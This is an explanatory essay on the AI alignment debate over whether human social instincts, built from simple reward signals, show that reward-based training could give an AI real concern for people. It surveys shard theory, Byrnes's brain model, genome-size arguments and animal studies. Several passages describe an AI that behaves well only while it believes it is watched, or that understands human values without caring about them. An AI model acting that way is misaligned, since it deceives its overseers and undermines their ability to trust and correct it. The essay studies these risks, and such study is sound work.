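# Human social instincts as evidence that simple reward signals can produce real concern for others

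## The argument, its premises and its history

Babies are born with fairly simple likes and dislikes. They dislike pain, enjoy warmth and want milk when they are hungry. Most grow into adults who love particular people, feel bad when a friend suffers and get angry when someone cheats a stranger. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, take this as evidence about AI. They argue that if crude rewards and some years of learning can turn an infant into a person who cares about others, then training an AI with fairly simple rewards might give it a lasting concern for people too. Critics reply that human concern is fragile, depends on particular brain circuits, never develops in some people and tends to fail when one side has all the power.

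The main texts making this argument date from 2022 and 2023, and most are essays on the web forums where alignment researchers debate.

### Rewards, learning and the trouble with goals

A reward signal is a number, or a signal in a brain, that represents how good the present moment is for a learner and strengthens whatever led to it. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on the neuroscience of motivation, describes the human version in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*. He says the brain has a reward function in which pain is bad, eating when hungry is good, and dozens of other things are good or bad. The genome specifies these innate drives, so a child does not have to learn that a burn hurts.

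Most of what an adult wants is more particular than that, and comes from lifetime learning, the learning one brain does between birth and death. Natural selection instead changes a species across generations, because some animals leave more offspring than others. Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, compares the speeds of the two processes. Even a brain that made only two updates a second would make about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection takes a single step. In most species, what an animal learns this way dies with it, but humans pass some of it on through culture.

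AI developers also use rewards. In reinforcement learning, they reward outcomes or actions to make the rewarded behaviour more likely, usually through gradient descent. A large neural network contains billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A program scores the network's performance, calculates which way to shift each weight to improve the score fastest, shifts them all by a small step, and repeats this until the score stops improving. Developers first train a language model this way to predict human-written text, a stage called pretraining. They then train it again using a score based on human judgements of its answers. This score, the reward, often comes from a second network that has learned to predict those judgements.

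None of this lets a developer write a goal into a network. The developer chooses a score, and the finished system wants, if it wants anything, whatever the weight changes happened to produce. *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*, by a campaigner for a moratorium on AI development, describes two problems. The first is that nobody knows how to specify a target that a system much smarter than people could safely pursue with all its ability. The second is that, even with such a target, someone would still have to find a network that pursues it rather than something else that coincided with it during training. An AI that wanted something unrelated to people would still get good scores if it understood that it needed them to get what it wanted. An AI could also know exactly what people want and not care, so teaching it more about human values does not obviously help.

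### Four people return a wallet

The argument is about motives, which are hard to infer from behaviour. Suppose four people each find a wallet in the street and return it to its owner. Anna imagines the owner searching her pockets in a panic and wants to spare her that. Ben sees that the wallet belongs to his mechanic and expects a favour in return. Chloe wants the owner to like her, and her friends to admire her when she tells them. Dev has noticed a camera over a shop door and is afraid of being caught if he keeps the wallet.

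All four acts are prosocial behaviour, which is action that benefits others, whatever its motive. Only Anna shows intrinsic care, which means wanting another's good for its own sake and not for reward, reputation or safety. Ben's motive is self-interested cooperation. Chloe wants to be liked, and Byrnes thinks people have a separate innate drive for this, called approval reward, which rewards them for believing that someone they like thinks well of them. Dev wants to stay out of trouble. Real people mix these motives, often without knowing the proportions, but the motives lead to different behaviour when circumstances change. Without the mechanic, the friends and the camera, only Anna would still have a reason to return the wallet.

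The whole argument depends on the difference between a reward that shapes a desire and a reward that is the thing desired. A sceptic might say that Anna, too, is after something for herself, the pleasant feeling of having helped. One way to test this is to have her choose between two outcomes. In the first, the owner gets the wallet, but Anna believes for the rest of her life that it went missing again. In the second, the owner never sees it, but Anna believes that all is well. She would choose the second if she wanted only the feeling, so if she chooses the first, she wants something for the owner, even if rewards in her own brain taught her to want it.

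The question matters for AI because a system could have any of these four motives and earn the same score during training. A system with Dev's motive behaves well as long as it believes someone is checking.

### The premises

Nora Belrose gave a brief version of the argument in September 2023, in *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay against a moratorium on AI research. Belrose wrote that human reward circuitry reliably gives people empathy for friends and acquaintances, parental instincts and a wish for revenge on those who harm them, using signals that are easy to trick and "simple enough to encode in the genome". Belrose took this to suggest that similarly simple reward functions could align AI of at least human level. The argument has four premises when spelled out.

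1. Inborn human reward is crude. The genome has room only for fairly simple signals, and those signals are easy to fool.
2. Lifetime learning under these signals reliably yields intrinsic care for at least some other people.
3. That care is robust. It lasts, and it holds when nobody is watching, when helping is costly and when the other person has no way to retaliate.
4. AI training is like this process in the ways that matter for forming values, or it gives designers more control than anyone has over a growing child.

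From these it follows that training with fairly simple rewards could give an AI robust care for people.

Belrose's list of what the reward system produces includes revenge. If an argument from human rewards to AI motives works, it applies to all the motives those rewards produce. Someone who wants the empathy without the vengefulness has to know which rewards lead to which, and the four premises don't cover that.

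Premise 4 also combines two rather different claims. If AI training resembles childhood, the human result carries over more or less automatically, but if designers merely have more control than parents do, it carries over only if they know how to use that control.

### Possible, likely, or a good place to look

The word "could" in the conclusion covers three claims, and people on both sides of the debate have slid between them.

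The weakest claim is that such care is possible. The human case serves as an existence proof, since at least one kind of learning system started with crude rewards and ended up caring about others. The claim requires premise 1, but premises 2 and 3 need to hold for only one person with ordinary inborn drives and durable concern for others, so the existence of selfish people is no objection. The only part of premise 4 it requires is the assumption that a machine could in principle learn in whatever way a brain does. The claim is hard to deny, but it gives a developer no method for producing such care and no estimate of how likely it is to develop.

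A much stronger claim is that care is likely by default, so developers who train AI in roughly the present way, with sensible rewards, should expect the AI to care about others. This claim requires the strongest version of all four premises. If the inborn human signals turn out to be elaborate, simple AI rewards don't closely resemble them. If human care is common but gives way under temptation or great power, an AI's care may do the same. The claim also requires an assumption missing from the premises, that the rewards developers actually use resemble human ones in the respect that produces kindness.

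The remaining claim, about research strategy, is that the way people come to care is the best place to look for a method. It needs weaker versions of premises 2 and 3 than the default claim does, because only some people, not most, have to come to care by a process that researchers can study. Differences between people even help, since comparing those who care with those who don't may show what makes the difference. Defenders point out that picking the most caring person out of a thousand takes only about ten bits of selection, equivalent to ten yes-or-no choices (2 to the tenth power is 1,024). If so little selection finds a markedly kinder person, they argue, the underlying process probably has room for improvement. Premise 1 matters here mostly because crude rewards leave less to discover and copy. Premise 4 has to hold in the sense that the mechanism, once somebody understands it, would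 work in an artificial network. Defenders compare this to flight, where the aerodynamics of a bird's wing also apply to aircraft that lift many tons, though no bird can lift even one. A critic can accept all of this and still think other lines of research are more promising.

### What evolution was supposed to show

The argument developed in response to an older, more pessimistic one that also starts from human beings. Natural selection favours genes whose carriers leave more copies of them, through their own children and through relatives, a success that biologists call inclusive genetic fitness. If natural selection is viewed as a training process, fitness was the score. After a very long time, that process produced people who mostly do not care about their genetic fitness. They want sex, food, friends and status, and they began using contraception when it became available. Eliezer Yudkowsky,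 a well-known pessimist about AI, made this point in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* in 2022. The lesson for AI is that training hard on a score can produce a capable system that wants something else.

In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between two invented characters, the pessimist says without qualification that the score scientists use to grow the first general AI will bear no resemblance to what the resulting superintelligence wants. His opponent, Simplicia, answers that experience flatly contradicts him. She says developers train deep learning systems for extremely specific tasks all the time, and that "We train for X and get X" ought to be an allowable step in a plan. Her reply has some force against the claim of no resemblance, but less against the worry about motives, because an AI with Dev's reasons for returning wallets would also do what it was trained to do.

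### The alien and the protein computers

Alex Turner took another route in a July 2022 essay, crediting Quintin Pope with the habit of asking first how humans get past a problem when stuck on how to give minds goals. His example was a standard exercise, to design an AI that maximises the amount of diamond in the world. Theorists had approached it with idealised mathematical agents and worried about how such an agent would still recognise diamonds once its picture of physics changed. Turner pointed out that some humans already care about diamonds, so there must be a true causal story of how they came to care, whereas an idea someone has made up has no such guarantee of being true.

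Turner then asked the reader to imagine a visit from an alien who says its people dealt with the alignment problem some time ago. They built computers out of protein, which represent humans in the thought experiment, and trained them, perhaps with only crude reward signals tied to the senses. Some of these computers ended up with human values. The alien has forgotten how the training worked and cannot promise that it would scale to greater intelligence, but it offers to leave a few billion of the computers behind for study. Turner thought that many alignment researchers should then drop what they were doing and work out how the aliens had got so far.

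The story is very persuasive, partly because it takes away the familiarity that makes human kindness look unremarkable. But the aliens in it seem to have aimed at good values, whereas natural selection has no aims. Turner noticed this difference and judged it irrelevant, because his point was only that such systems exist and that their existence has an explanation. He was right with respect to the claims that care is possible and that the human case is worth studying. The difference matters more for the claim that care is likely by default, because a designer who tried to produce kindness and succeeded would be much stronger evidence that designers can do it than an accident would be.

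Turner and Pope did not make the default claim in this essay. Turner said that he did not want to reason from the bare human example, as in "alignment works for dogs and people, so it may work for slightly superhuman machines". He wanted to understand the mechanism well enough to build an AI that made diamonds, or one that pressed green buttons forever, if he wanted to. He also granted that humans might have special features of brain architecture without which they would develop quite different values, and said that this would be important to know.

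### Why compare AI training with one lifetime

The two authors became associated with shard theory, the view that values are context-dependent influences on decisions, built up by past rewards. Interviewing Pope, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, Filan (2023) introduced shard theory as a perspective focused on what AI training and human learning within a lifetime have in common. In an April 2023 essay, Pope argued for preferring that comparison to the evolutionary one. The essay mainly disputed the "sharp left turn", a feared moment when an AI's abilities suddenly spread across many fields while the methods that had kept it well behaved stop working, but part of it dealt directly with genetic fitness.

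Pessimists usually argue that natural selection trained humans on the savanna, and that once humans lived in cities, their behaviour no longer matched the goal of that training. Pope objects that nobody alive today was trained on the savanna. A modern person's brain started learning at birth, in the modern world, from the rewards and surprises it met there. Ancient and modern humans are therefore two separate training runs of a similar system on different data. AI developers want to know what one trained system will do when it meets something new, and the difference in behaviour between ancient and modern humans provides little evidence about that.

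| | Natural selection | Lifetime learning | AI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | how common genes are in a species | connections in one brain | weights of one network |
| What drives the change | who leaves descendants | reward signals and errors of prediction | the training score |
| How often | once a generation | perhaps a billion times in 20 years | at every training step |

The table also shows why Pope is hardly surprised that humans fail to pursue fitness. No brain has ever received a reward for increasing the frequency of its genes. Natural selection acted indirectly, by shaping the learning process, which then ran for a lifetime on signals such as sweetness and pain. To reproduce the mistake, Pope says, an AI developer would have to build an inner learner whose own score did not include human values, give it billions of times more optimisation than the outer process had,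 and let it run without supervision. He compares using evolution as a warning to expecting other carmakers to learn much from the exploding cars of a firm run by insane space clowns, who fitted landmines as hubcaps.

Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*, a profile of Pope, reports that the essay won the $50,000 first prize in a contest run by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in September 2023. *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* notes that Pope argues the history of human evolution supports no one's side, including his own. That description is fair, but even if natural selection is a bad model of AI training, it does not follow that childhood is a good one. Pope and Turner defend the comparison with childhood on the grounds that in both cases a signal directly and repeatedly adjusts the same system that acts. A critic can dispute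 how far this similarity goes.

Others read evolution's record as a success. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* points out that human intelligence enormously increased human genetic fitness, as the size of the population shows. It adds that if intelligent species regularly lost interest in reproducing, the historical record should show intelligent dinosaurs that suddenly died out and ruined cities built by early relatives of the elephant. Evolution's record shows that drives can serve a goal quite well without anyone holding that goal. This is somewhat reassuring about outcomes so far, but it isn't evidence of real concern for others.

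### From a research tip to a forecast

The conclusion became stronger between 2022 and the end of 2023. Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* refers readers to Turner and Pope's *Humans provide an untapped wealth of evidence about alignment*, but it makes a forecast where Turner had proposed a research programme. Belrose agrees that humans are not "aligned to evolution" and says they are instead aligned to the values their reward system predictably produces in their environment. Without the word "predictably" this claim would say almost nothing, since any creature is aligned to the values it ends up with. Belrose argues that an anthropologist 100,000 years ago could have listed empathy, parental feeling and revenge as human universals and correctly forecast that they would last. In AI training, on Belrose's account, people take the place of the innate reward system, and the values to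 expect are the obvious ones that a psychologist would see in the AI during training.

Late in 2023, Pope and Belrose co-wrote "AI is easy to control", which put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 percent. They wrote that raising children and training pets are alignment problems that people solve routinely, and that both seem much harder than training a friendly AI, because developers can inspect and adjust every weight in a network. This makes the argument depend mostly on the second half of premise 4. It needed support beyond premise 3, because Belrose had already weakened that premise in the September essay by conceding that many people are selfish "when they can get away with it".

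Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group known for its pessimism, answered in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* that a developer who gets a sufficiently powerful AI wrong dies and so cannot penalize the answer, retrain and try again, whereas parents of a difficult child normally can try again. In *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*, the moratorium campaigner objects to the comparison with children itself. The campaigner says that children are born wired to want things like chocolate and cooperation, so parents never have to specify everything they value. If the same parents had an alien child whose wiring attached goodness to sorting pebbles, their rewards might teach it their language but leave it as devoted to pebbles as before. Belrose's premise allows for inborn wiring, but holds that it must be simple because the genome has to encode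 it. The dispute therefore depends in part on how much the genome specifies about other people before a child has met any, which is a question for biologists.

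## How simple the inborn reward signals are

Premise 1 is that inborn human reward is crude, and people in this debate mean at least three things by "crude". They may mean that the reward signal is short to describe, so that someone who understood it could write it in a few pages of code. They may mean that it depends only on raw sensation, such as a sweet taste or a loud noise, and not on anything a person has to learn, such as who their friends are. Or they may mean that it is imprecise and responds to many things besides the ones that helped our ancestors survive. The reward for sweetness fits all three descriptions, and artificial sweeteners work because it is imprecise.

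Social rewards are harder to classify. "Feel good when a friend is happy" is a short rule, but it only works in someone who has learned who their friends are and how they look when happy. A list of ten thousand smells, with an exact reward for each, would depend only on sensation, but it would be long and precise.

The three meanings also support different hopes about AI. If the human reward signal has a short description, researchers have less to discover. If it depends only on sensation, a developer may not have to locate the concept of a person inside a network before rewarding concern for people. And if an imprecise signal can produce kind adults, an imprecise score might be good enough for training an AI.

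### What the size of the genome rules out

The usual argument that inborn reward signals must have a short description is based on the size of the genome. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, the chemical letters of DNA. Each is one of four possible letters and so carries 2 bits of information, which gives a total of 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes. That has to cover the entire body, not just the brain. An adult brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and storing even one bit for each would take about 16,000 times the genome's capacity.

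So the genome cannot specify each connection in an adult brain. Pope concludes that most of the information in a brain must come from learning. That is probably right, but the arithmetic alone doesn't prove it, because a short program can produce a very large output. A few lines of code can print a billion digits of pi, and a few growth rules, repeated many times, can build a lot of the brain's structure without any learning. The genome can also rely on conditions that never change, which isn't learning either. Lungs, for example, need oxygen to grow properly.

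The bound is also very loose for rewards. At 40 characters a line, 775 megabytes would hold about 19 million lines of code, and even one percent of it would hold more than 190,000, which is too long for a simple reward function. A reward network with a billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 gigabytes, which is more than the whole genome. Belrose's phrase "simple enough to encode in the genome" is justified if it means only that the genome's specification of reward is shorter than such a network.

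### Why no gene can point at a friend

Turner's 2022 *human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* makes a different argument, which would still work if the genome were a hundred times larger. A developer who wants an AI to value trees might try, before training starts, to write a program that reads the AI's network and counts the trees the AI believes exist. The AI will probably learn a concept of a tree, but the developer cannot know in advance which weights will hold it, and so cannot specify which weights the program should read.

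Genes similarly cannot wire a reward to the nerve cells that represent learned ideas, such as what a friend is or what death is, because those cells differ from one person to the next. Sensation is an exception because the cells that lead from the eye to the brain are in a predictable place, so the genome could attach a detector for cute faces to them and have it trigger reward. But Turner inferred that no inborn circuit directly detects whether someone is thinking about their family, suspects a scam or believes that another person has higher status.

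One way around this would be for everybody to store the concept of a person in roughly the same place, so that an inborn circuit could be wired to it. Turner replied that the brains of people born blind are organised quite differently, so the circuit would be wired to the wrong place. Blind people still care about others, which suggests that no such circuit is responsible. Turner put the chance that some other workaround had evolved below 4 percent, raised it to about 8 percent after a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, and later lowered it to 3 percent.

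Those numbers reflect high confidence, but several people who replied to the essay thought it had missed likely mechanisms. One suggested that the genome might hold a few compressed examples of a thing, and that a circuit could then connect itself to the cells that respond most strongly to them. Turner thought that schemes like this tend to sound workable but fail when tried. Another critic pointed out that animals regulated hunger, fear and mating long before they had a cortex. On this account, the newer parts of the brain learn to predict those older bodily states, so the thought of a dangerous-looking man with a weapon sets off ancient fear circuits without any gene having to locate the concept of a weapon. Turner agreed that the essay should have discussed the older circuits, but wanted evidence that they give the genome access to abstract ideas.

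Part of this dispute is over the meaning of "direct access". Both sides accept that genes influence whom people care about, and Turner's argument rules out only one way they could do so. The argument gives good support for the claim that inborn reward starts from sensation, if sensations from inside the body count. Turner also took it as strong evidence that the inborn machinery is relatively simple, but that follows less easily, because a genome limited to rules about sensations could still contain a very long list of them.

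### The learned brain and the specified brain

Byrnes accepts a version of the same obstacle and builds an account of the brain around it. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems* he divides the brain by whether a part learns from scratch, meaning that its output is useless at first and becomes useful only through experience. He estimates that more than 90 percent of the human brain by volume learns this way, including the cortex (the folded outer layer) and the striatum (a deeper region involved in choosing actions). The genome specifies most of the rest in detail, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem at the base of the brain. In Byrnes's account, this part supplies the reward signals that train the part that learns.

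The specified part cannot access information stored in the learned part, so it needs its own way to detect things. The eyes send information both to the visual cortex, which learns what things look like, and to the superior colliculus, a brainstem structure with built-in detectors. The specified part has no such detectors for debt, popularity or soy sauce, but it can detect some threats. In mice, an expanding dark shape overhead, which usually means a bird of prey, triggers escape through a brainstem circuit that works without learning.

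In this picture inborn reward is sensory, but Byrnes suggests it is somewhat untidy, comparing the specified part to the code in corporate tax software, with its separate rules for California and Texas. Studies of brain cells give this some support. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, review recent atlases of the mouse brain that sort nerve cells by which genes are active in them. The cortex and cerebellum have the most cells, but they largely repeat the same few types. The greatest variety is in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, where small clusters often have cell types of their own. Chen and Macosko conclude that evolution has built a "high-dimensional" reward function there, with a great many separate considerations.

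The atlases are good evidence that these regions are complex, but weaker evidence that reward is, because the same regions control breathing and swallowing, and swallowing alone requires dozens of muscles to contract in the right order. The two biologists' interpretation is also not independent of Byrnes, whom they thank for inspiring it and for helping with the writing. Still, the hundreds of specialised cell types are a reason not to be sure that the human reward function would fit on a page.

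Learned material can also affect reward indirectly. The magazine Asterisk gives the example of young songbirds, which memorise an older bird's song and then practise it thousands of times. Although no gene contains that song, cells that release dopamine, a chemical involved in reward learning, respond according to whether each note came closer to the remembered song or further from it. Byrnes explains cases like this by proposing that the learned part includes many small predictors, each of which learns to anticipate one signal from the specified part. Each predictor learns from experience, but its output travels along a connection laid down by the genome. An inborn circuit can therefore respond to a learned pattern without any gene specifying where the pattern is stored.

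### Faces and red boxes

The best-studied inborn social signals are about as imprecise as Belrose's argument needs them to be. Newborns prefer to look at patterns that resemble faces, and the review *Face detection mechanisms* cites reports of this within minutes of birth. Even a few minutes might allow some learning, so *The Evolution of Social Orienting* (Rosa Salva, Farroni and colleagues, 2011) compared human newborns with newly hatched chicks that had never seen a face. The researchers showed both groups the same pictures of human faces, alongside patches of visual noise with matching colours and mix of fine and coarse detail. The chicks could walk along a runway towards either picture, while the researchers recorded where the babies looked. The chicks approached the face and stayed near it, and the babies turned to it more and looked at it for longer.

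The template behind this preference seems to be little more than three dark blobs in a triangle on an oval background. It isn't specific to the chick's own species. In earlier experiments that Rosa Salva and colleagues summarise, chicks found a stuffed duck or a stuffed polecat as attractive as a stuffed hen, although polecats eat chickens.

Some researchers think the human signal is cruder still. The review *Face Processing in Early Development* describes their theory that newborns prefer patterns with more features in the upper half, perhaps because the eye is more sensitive there. Chicks preferred face-like patterns however many features were in the upper half, which counts against this theory, but the human case is less settled. *Development of Attention to Faces during the First 3 Years* reports that in most studies, babies' preference for still pictures of faces fades between one and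 three months of age and then returns. A plausible explanation is that an inborn bias directs attention to faces for a few weeks, until the part of the brain that learns has had enough practice to take over, though babies of that age are difficult to test.

Filial imprinting starts with a crude signal and produces an attachment to one individual. Soon after hatching, a chick or duckling learns the appearance of a conspicuous object, normally its mother, and then follows it. In experiments reviewed in McCabe's *Filial Imprinting* (2026), researchers showed chicks either a rotating red box lit from inside or a rotating blue cylinder. Later they gave each chick a choice between the two and measured what percentage of its approach went to the familiar one. Fifteen minutes with the box was enough to produce a clear preference for it two days later. With longer exposure, chicks can learn finer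 distinctions. After four 50-minute sessions with a lifelike model hen, they could tell it from another model with similar plumage.

The memory formed during imprinting is in a small area of the chick's forebrain. Chicks do not imprint if surgeons remove this area beforehand, and McCabe reports no other detectable effect on their behaviour. In one experiment, researchers stimulated the area with electrical pulses at one of two rates for a total of five hours. The chicks afterwards approached a light that flashed at the same rate.

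Byrnes suggests how such a system could work in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 13. Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, though he says he has not read the imprinting literature deeply. In his proposal, an inborn visual circuit detects anything roughly like a mother during a short period after hatching, and its signal trains a predictor to respond to whatever the chick is seeing. Once this training permanently stops, the predictor responds to one particular hen, or one particular box, and an inborn circuit can reward the chick for staying close to it. The detector can be crude because, under natural conditions, the large moving thing next to a new chick is nearly always its mother.

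Even in chick imprinting, the inborn part involves more than one rule. *Functional MRI of imprinting memory in awake newborn domestic chicks* lists unlearned preferences for the colour red, for things that move by themselves, for face-like patterns and for the way living animals move. Cherepov, Tiunova and Anokhin (2022), in *The power of innate*, trained chicks with either a stuffed fowl or a red box and found that they always approached the fowl more during training. In an older experiment, chicks tested a day after imprinting preferred the stuffed fowl even if they had imprinted on the box. The box experiments therefore slightly overstate how readily chicks accept any object.

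These experiments are still good evidence for premise 1, because they show that a few imprecise rules about sensation, plus a normal environment, can attach an animal to a specific individual that its genes could not have specified. But the chick wants to be near its mother, and nothing in these experiments suggests that it wants her to be well. The result also depends heavily on what is nearby in the first days, so a developer would have to get that early environment right.

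### Voles and lonely mice

Research on voles, small rodents, once seemed to show that even lasting bonds between adults have a very simple basis. Prairie voles form long-term pairs, but meadow voles mostly don't. In 2004 Miranda Lim and colleagues used a virus to carry a prairie vole gene into the forebrains of male meadow voles. The gene codes for a receptor for vasopressin, a hormone that also carries signals between nerve cells. Afterwards the males preferred to huddle with a familiar female rather than a stranger, much as male prairie voles do.

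For one added gene to produce bonding, the meadow voles must already have had circuits for recognising individuals, for finding contact rewarding and for linking the two. In 2023 Kristen Berendzen and colleagues used gene editing to breed prairie voles that had no working oxytocin receptors from conception, and the animals still formed pair bonds. Biologists had long regarded oxytocin, a related hormone, as essential to pair bonding, partly because drugs that block its receptor interfere with bonding. The 2023 finding doesn't conflict with the meadow vole result, which concerned a different receptor. Together they suggest that a small genetic change can have a large social effect in a brain that already has the right circuits, and that bonding does not depend on any single mechanism that researchers could simply copy.

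A 2025 study in *Nature* from Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that help control an unpleasant state resembling loneliness, Asterisk reports. Isolation brings on this state, which makes mice seek company and interact more when they are reunited. One group of cells is active while a mouse is alone and another when it rejoins the others, much as separate signals start and stop eating. Mice also required touch to satisfy the need for company. Turner's argument would predict this sort of signal, because an inborn circuit can register company through the skin without any concept of a companion. A companion's presence also satisfies the need whether or not the companion is happy.

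### Miller's objection from heritable values

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, objected in 2022 that shard theory comes too close to treating the mind as a blank slate. His main evidence was heritability, the share of the differences between people in a population that is associated with differences in their genes. Researchers often estimate it by comparing identical twins, who share nearly all their DNA, with fraternal twins, who share about half the DNA that varies between people. Miller cited a 2015 analysis of 17,804 traits in more than 14 million pairs of twins, which found an average heritability of 49 percent. Political values are about 40 percent heritable, and studies have also found heritable differences in moral intuitions and callousness. Growing up in the same household usually explains much less of the variation between people.

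Miller added that the heritability of behaviour tends to rise between childhood and adulthood. If genes only set up a few basic rewards before birth and experience did the rest, he argued, genetic influence should fade with age. He also thought Turner's argument would wrongly imply that genes cannot specify a spine, since the genome has no access to a finished spine either.

Pope answered that shard theory is about how genes affect values and does not claim that their effect is small. His rough guess was that genes explain about half of the variation. People can inherit different reward circuits, and he pointed to the domestication of foxes, which breeders could hardly have achieved if all foxes had the same circuits. Rewards also continue to act throughout life. An artificial agent behaves randomly at the start of reinforcement learning, and its behaviour increasingly reflects its reward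 function as training continues, so a rise in heritability with age is roughly what Pope would expect. Turner compared this with mathematical ability, which is heritable even though natural selection can hardly have built in a knowledge of algebra, so genes presumably affect it through general features of how a brain learns. The spine is a different case because it does not have to be connected to an idea that the person will learn years later.

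These replies answer most of the objection. Heritability measures differences between people, so it can't show how long or how sensory the inborn specification is. Genes are the reason people have two eyes, yet the heritability of the number of eyes is close to zero, because most people with one eye lost the other through injury or disease. Miller's evidence is a problem for the idea that a single human reward function produces much the same adult every time. If ordinary genetic variation noticeably shifts people's values, the details of the reward signal matter, and an approximate copy might produce a noticeably different result.

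### Simple is not the same as known

Byrnes guesses that the inborn drives behind compassion would take hundreds of lines of pseudocode (an informal outline of a computer program), and that the whole human reward system might take thousands. An adult's learned desires would take millions or billions. He therefore agrees with Pope and Belrose that inborn reward is simple compared with a large neural network. But nobody knows what those hundreds of lines are, so he asks why their simplicity should reassure anyone.

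Byrnes is right that the reward program's being short doesn't make it much easier to find. There are far more possible programs of a few hundred lines than anybody could ever try. Testing even one would mean training an AI from scratch and then finding out whether it cared about people or only behaved well because it knew it was being watched. The estimate of hundreds of lines is also a guess, since nobody has written the program down, and Byrnes allows elsewhere that the circuits may turn out to be "a frightfully complicated mess". He also expects developers to leave out social drives by default, because a machine doesn't need them to be intelligent.

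If the drives behind compassion took millions of lines of code, there would be little hope of working them out from brain research, but a determined group of scientists might manage a few hundred. Byrnes is trying to identify these drives, and his candidates include approval reward and sympathy reward. So the simplicity of the inborn signal is a good reason to study how people come to care about each other, though it gives little reason to expect an AI to care about others when its developers have used a different signal.

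Belrose could answer that developers don't need to recover the human signal, because they can train an AI on people's judgements of its behaviour. Byrnes replies that those judgements come from adults, and so reflect both inborn drives and decades of experience. One of his examples is laughter. Its inborn trigger may be something like mild danger in an otherwise safe situation, which would explain why tickling makes babies laugh. A network trained on which jokes adults find funny learns about their sense of humour but very little about that trigger. Adult judgements might still make a good reward for an AI, perhaps a better one than a copy of human instincts, but the evidence for that would have to come from AI systems trained that way, not from the simplicity of a baby's reward signals.

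## How a simple signal could turn into concern for another person

Anna, who returned the wallet to spare its owner a panic, started life as a baby who wanted milk and warmth. Two accounts of how such a baby comes to care about other people have shaped this debate. Pope and Turner's shard theory relies on ordinary rewards and learning. Byrnes thinks ordinary learning would wear away such concern, so he adds an innate drive that responds to how other people seem to feel.

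### A friend's smile

*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Turner was a postdoc, illustrates the theory with someone whose friend smiles at them. The smile activates the person's reward circuitry, which triggers credit assignment, the process that determines which earlier thoughts or actions a reward strengthens. Thoughts that came just before the smile, such as a decision to spend time with the friend or an idea for a joke, become more likely in similar situations. After many such rewards, the person has a lasting tendency to decide in the friend's favour, which Pope and Turner call a shard.

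A shard influences decisions only in some situations. A friendship shard has a lot of influence when the friend calls, and hardly any when the person is filling in a tax return. Shards also become more sophisticated as the person learns more about the world. A toddler may only want to be near people who are smiling. An older child knows that a friend has good and bad days even when nobody else is around, so rewards can also strengthen the child's thoughts about those days.

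Whether this leads to care depends on what the person is thinking about when the reward arrives. Someone who pictures a friend's delight while planning a surprise party for them will come to value that delight, but someone who pictures the friend's gratitude will come to value gratitude, which is closer to Chloe's reason for returning the wallet. Byrnes agrees with this part. In *Social drives 1*, he defines a desire as a learned concept that was active immediately before a reward and so now seems good as an end in itself.

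Turner used the same idea to argue that learners need not want reward. *Reward is not the optimization target* describes an artificial agent rewarded for picking up trash. The reward strengthens whatever the agent was doing, such as recognising trash, looking for it and putting it away. The agent need not think about the reward or pursue it for this to happen. Anna's concern for the owner could have formed in the same way.

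On the podcast AXRP, Pope adds that values affect which plans occur to people. When people imagine getting someone's mother out of a burning building, they think of firefighters rescuing her, not of blowing up the building, though the explosion would also get her body out. By the time people compare their options, they have already left out most of the terrible ones.

In the last step of the account, a shard can lead a person to act in ways that preserve it. Someone with a friendship shard phones the friend and they meet, which brings more of the rewards that built the shard. People who understand how they learn can preserve their shards deliberately. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes says he has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted, and he calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration". Similarly, a person might turn down a job abroad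 because they expect that after a few years there they would no longer care about their friends at home.

### Ten visits without a smile

Some arithmetic shows how much this self-protection would have to achieve. Suppose the brain stores a number V for how good it expects a meeting with a certain friend to be. After each meeting it moves V a fifth of the way towards the reward r that the meeting actually brought:

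V ← V + 0.2(r − V)

The difference r − V is the prediction error, and psychologists have used equations of this form since the 1970s to describe how animals learn from reward. Suppose V starts at 0 and each cheerful meeting brings a reward of 1. Over five meetings, V rises to 0.2, 0.36, 0.49, 0.59 and 0.67. Then the friend falls seriously ill and can no longer joke or smile, so meetings bring no reward. Each visit now lowers V by a fifth, and after ten visits V is 0.07.

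Many people keep visiting a sick friend, but in this model they would lose interest just when the friend needed them most. A slower learning rate wouldn't help much, because the attachment would fade more slowly but also take longer to form. The model also leaves out the friend's welfare. V measures only how rewarding meetings are for the visitor, so a hired actor with an equally nice smile would have the same V.

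Now suppose the reward also includes any improvement in how the friend seems to feel, multiplied by a weight w. A visit takes 2 units of effort and makes the friend 5 units better off, so its total reward is 5w − 2, which is positive if w is greater than 0.4. If w is 0.6, the visit brings a reward of 1, as much as the friend's smiles used to, and ten visits raise V from 0.67 to 0.96. If w is 0.3, the total is −0.5 and the visitor stays at home. Someone whose w for an enemy was below −0.4 would put in 2 units of effort to make the enemy 5 units worse off.

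The units are invented, and nobody has measured w. But the example shows why plain association looks too weak to sustain care. Under association alone, concern for a friend depends on other rewards continuing to arrive, whereas a sympathy term makes helping the friend rewarding in itself.

### Can a value defend itself?

A shard theorist can object that a single number per friend is too crude a model. If shards depend on context, ten grim hospital visits should mainly weaken the wish to visit hospitals. Animal experiments give this some support. Pavlov's dogs stopped salivating at a signal when it no longer brought food, but salivated at it again after a rest. In later experiments, moving an animal to a different cage was enough to revive a faded response. Unrewarded experience seems to suppress old learning more than erase it.

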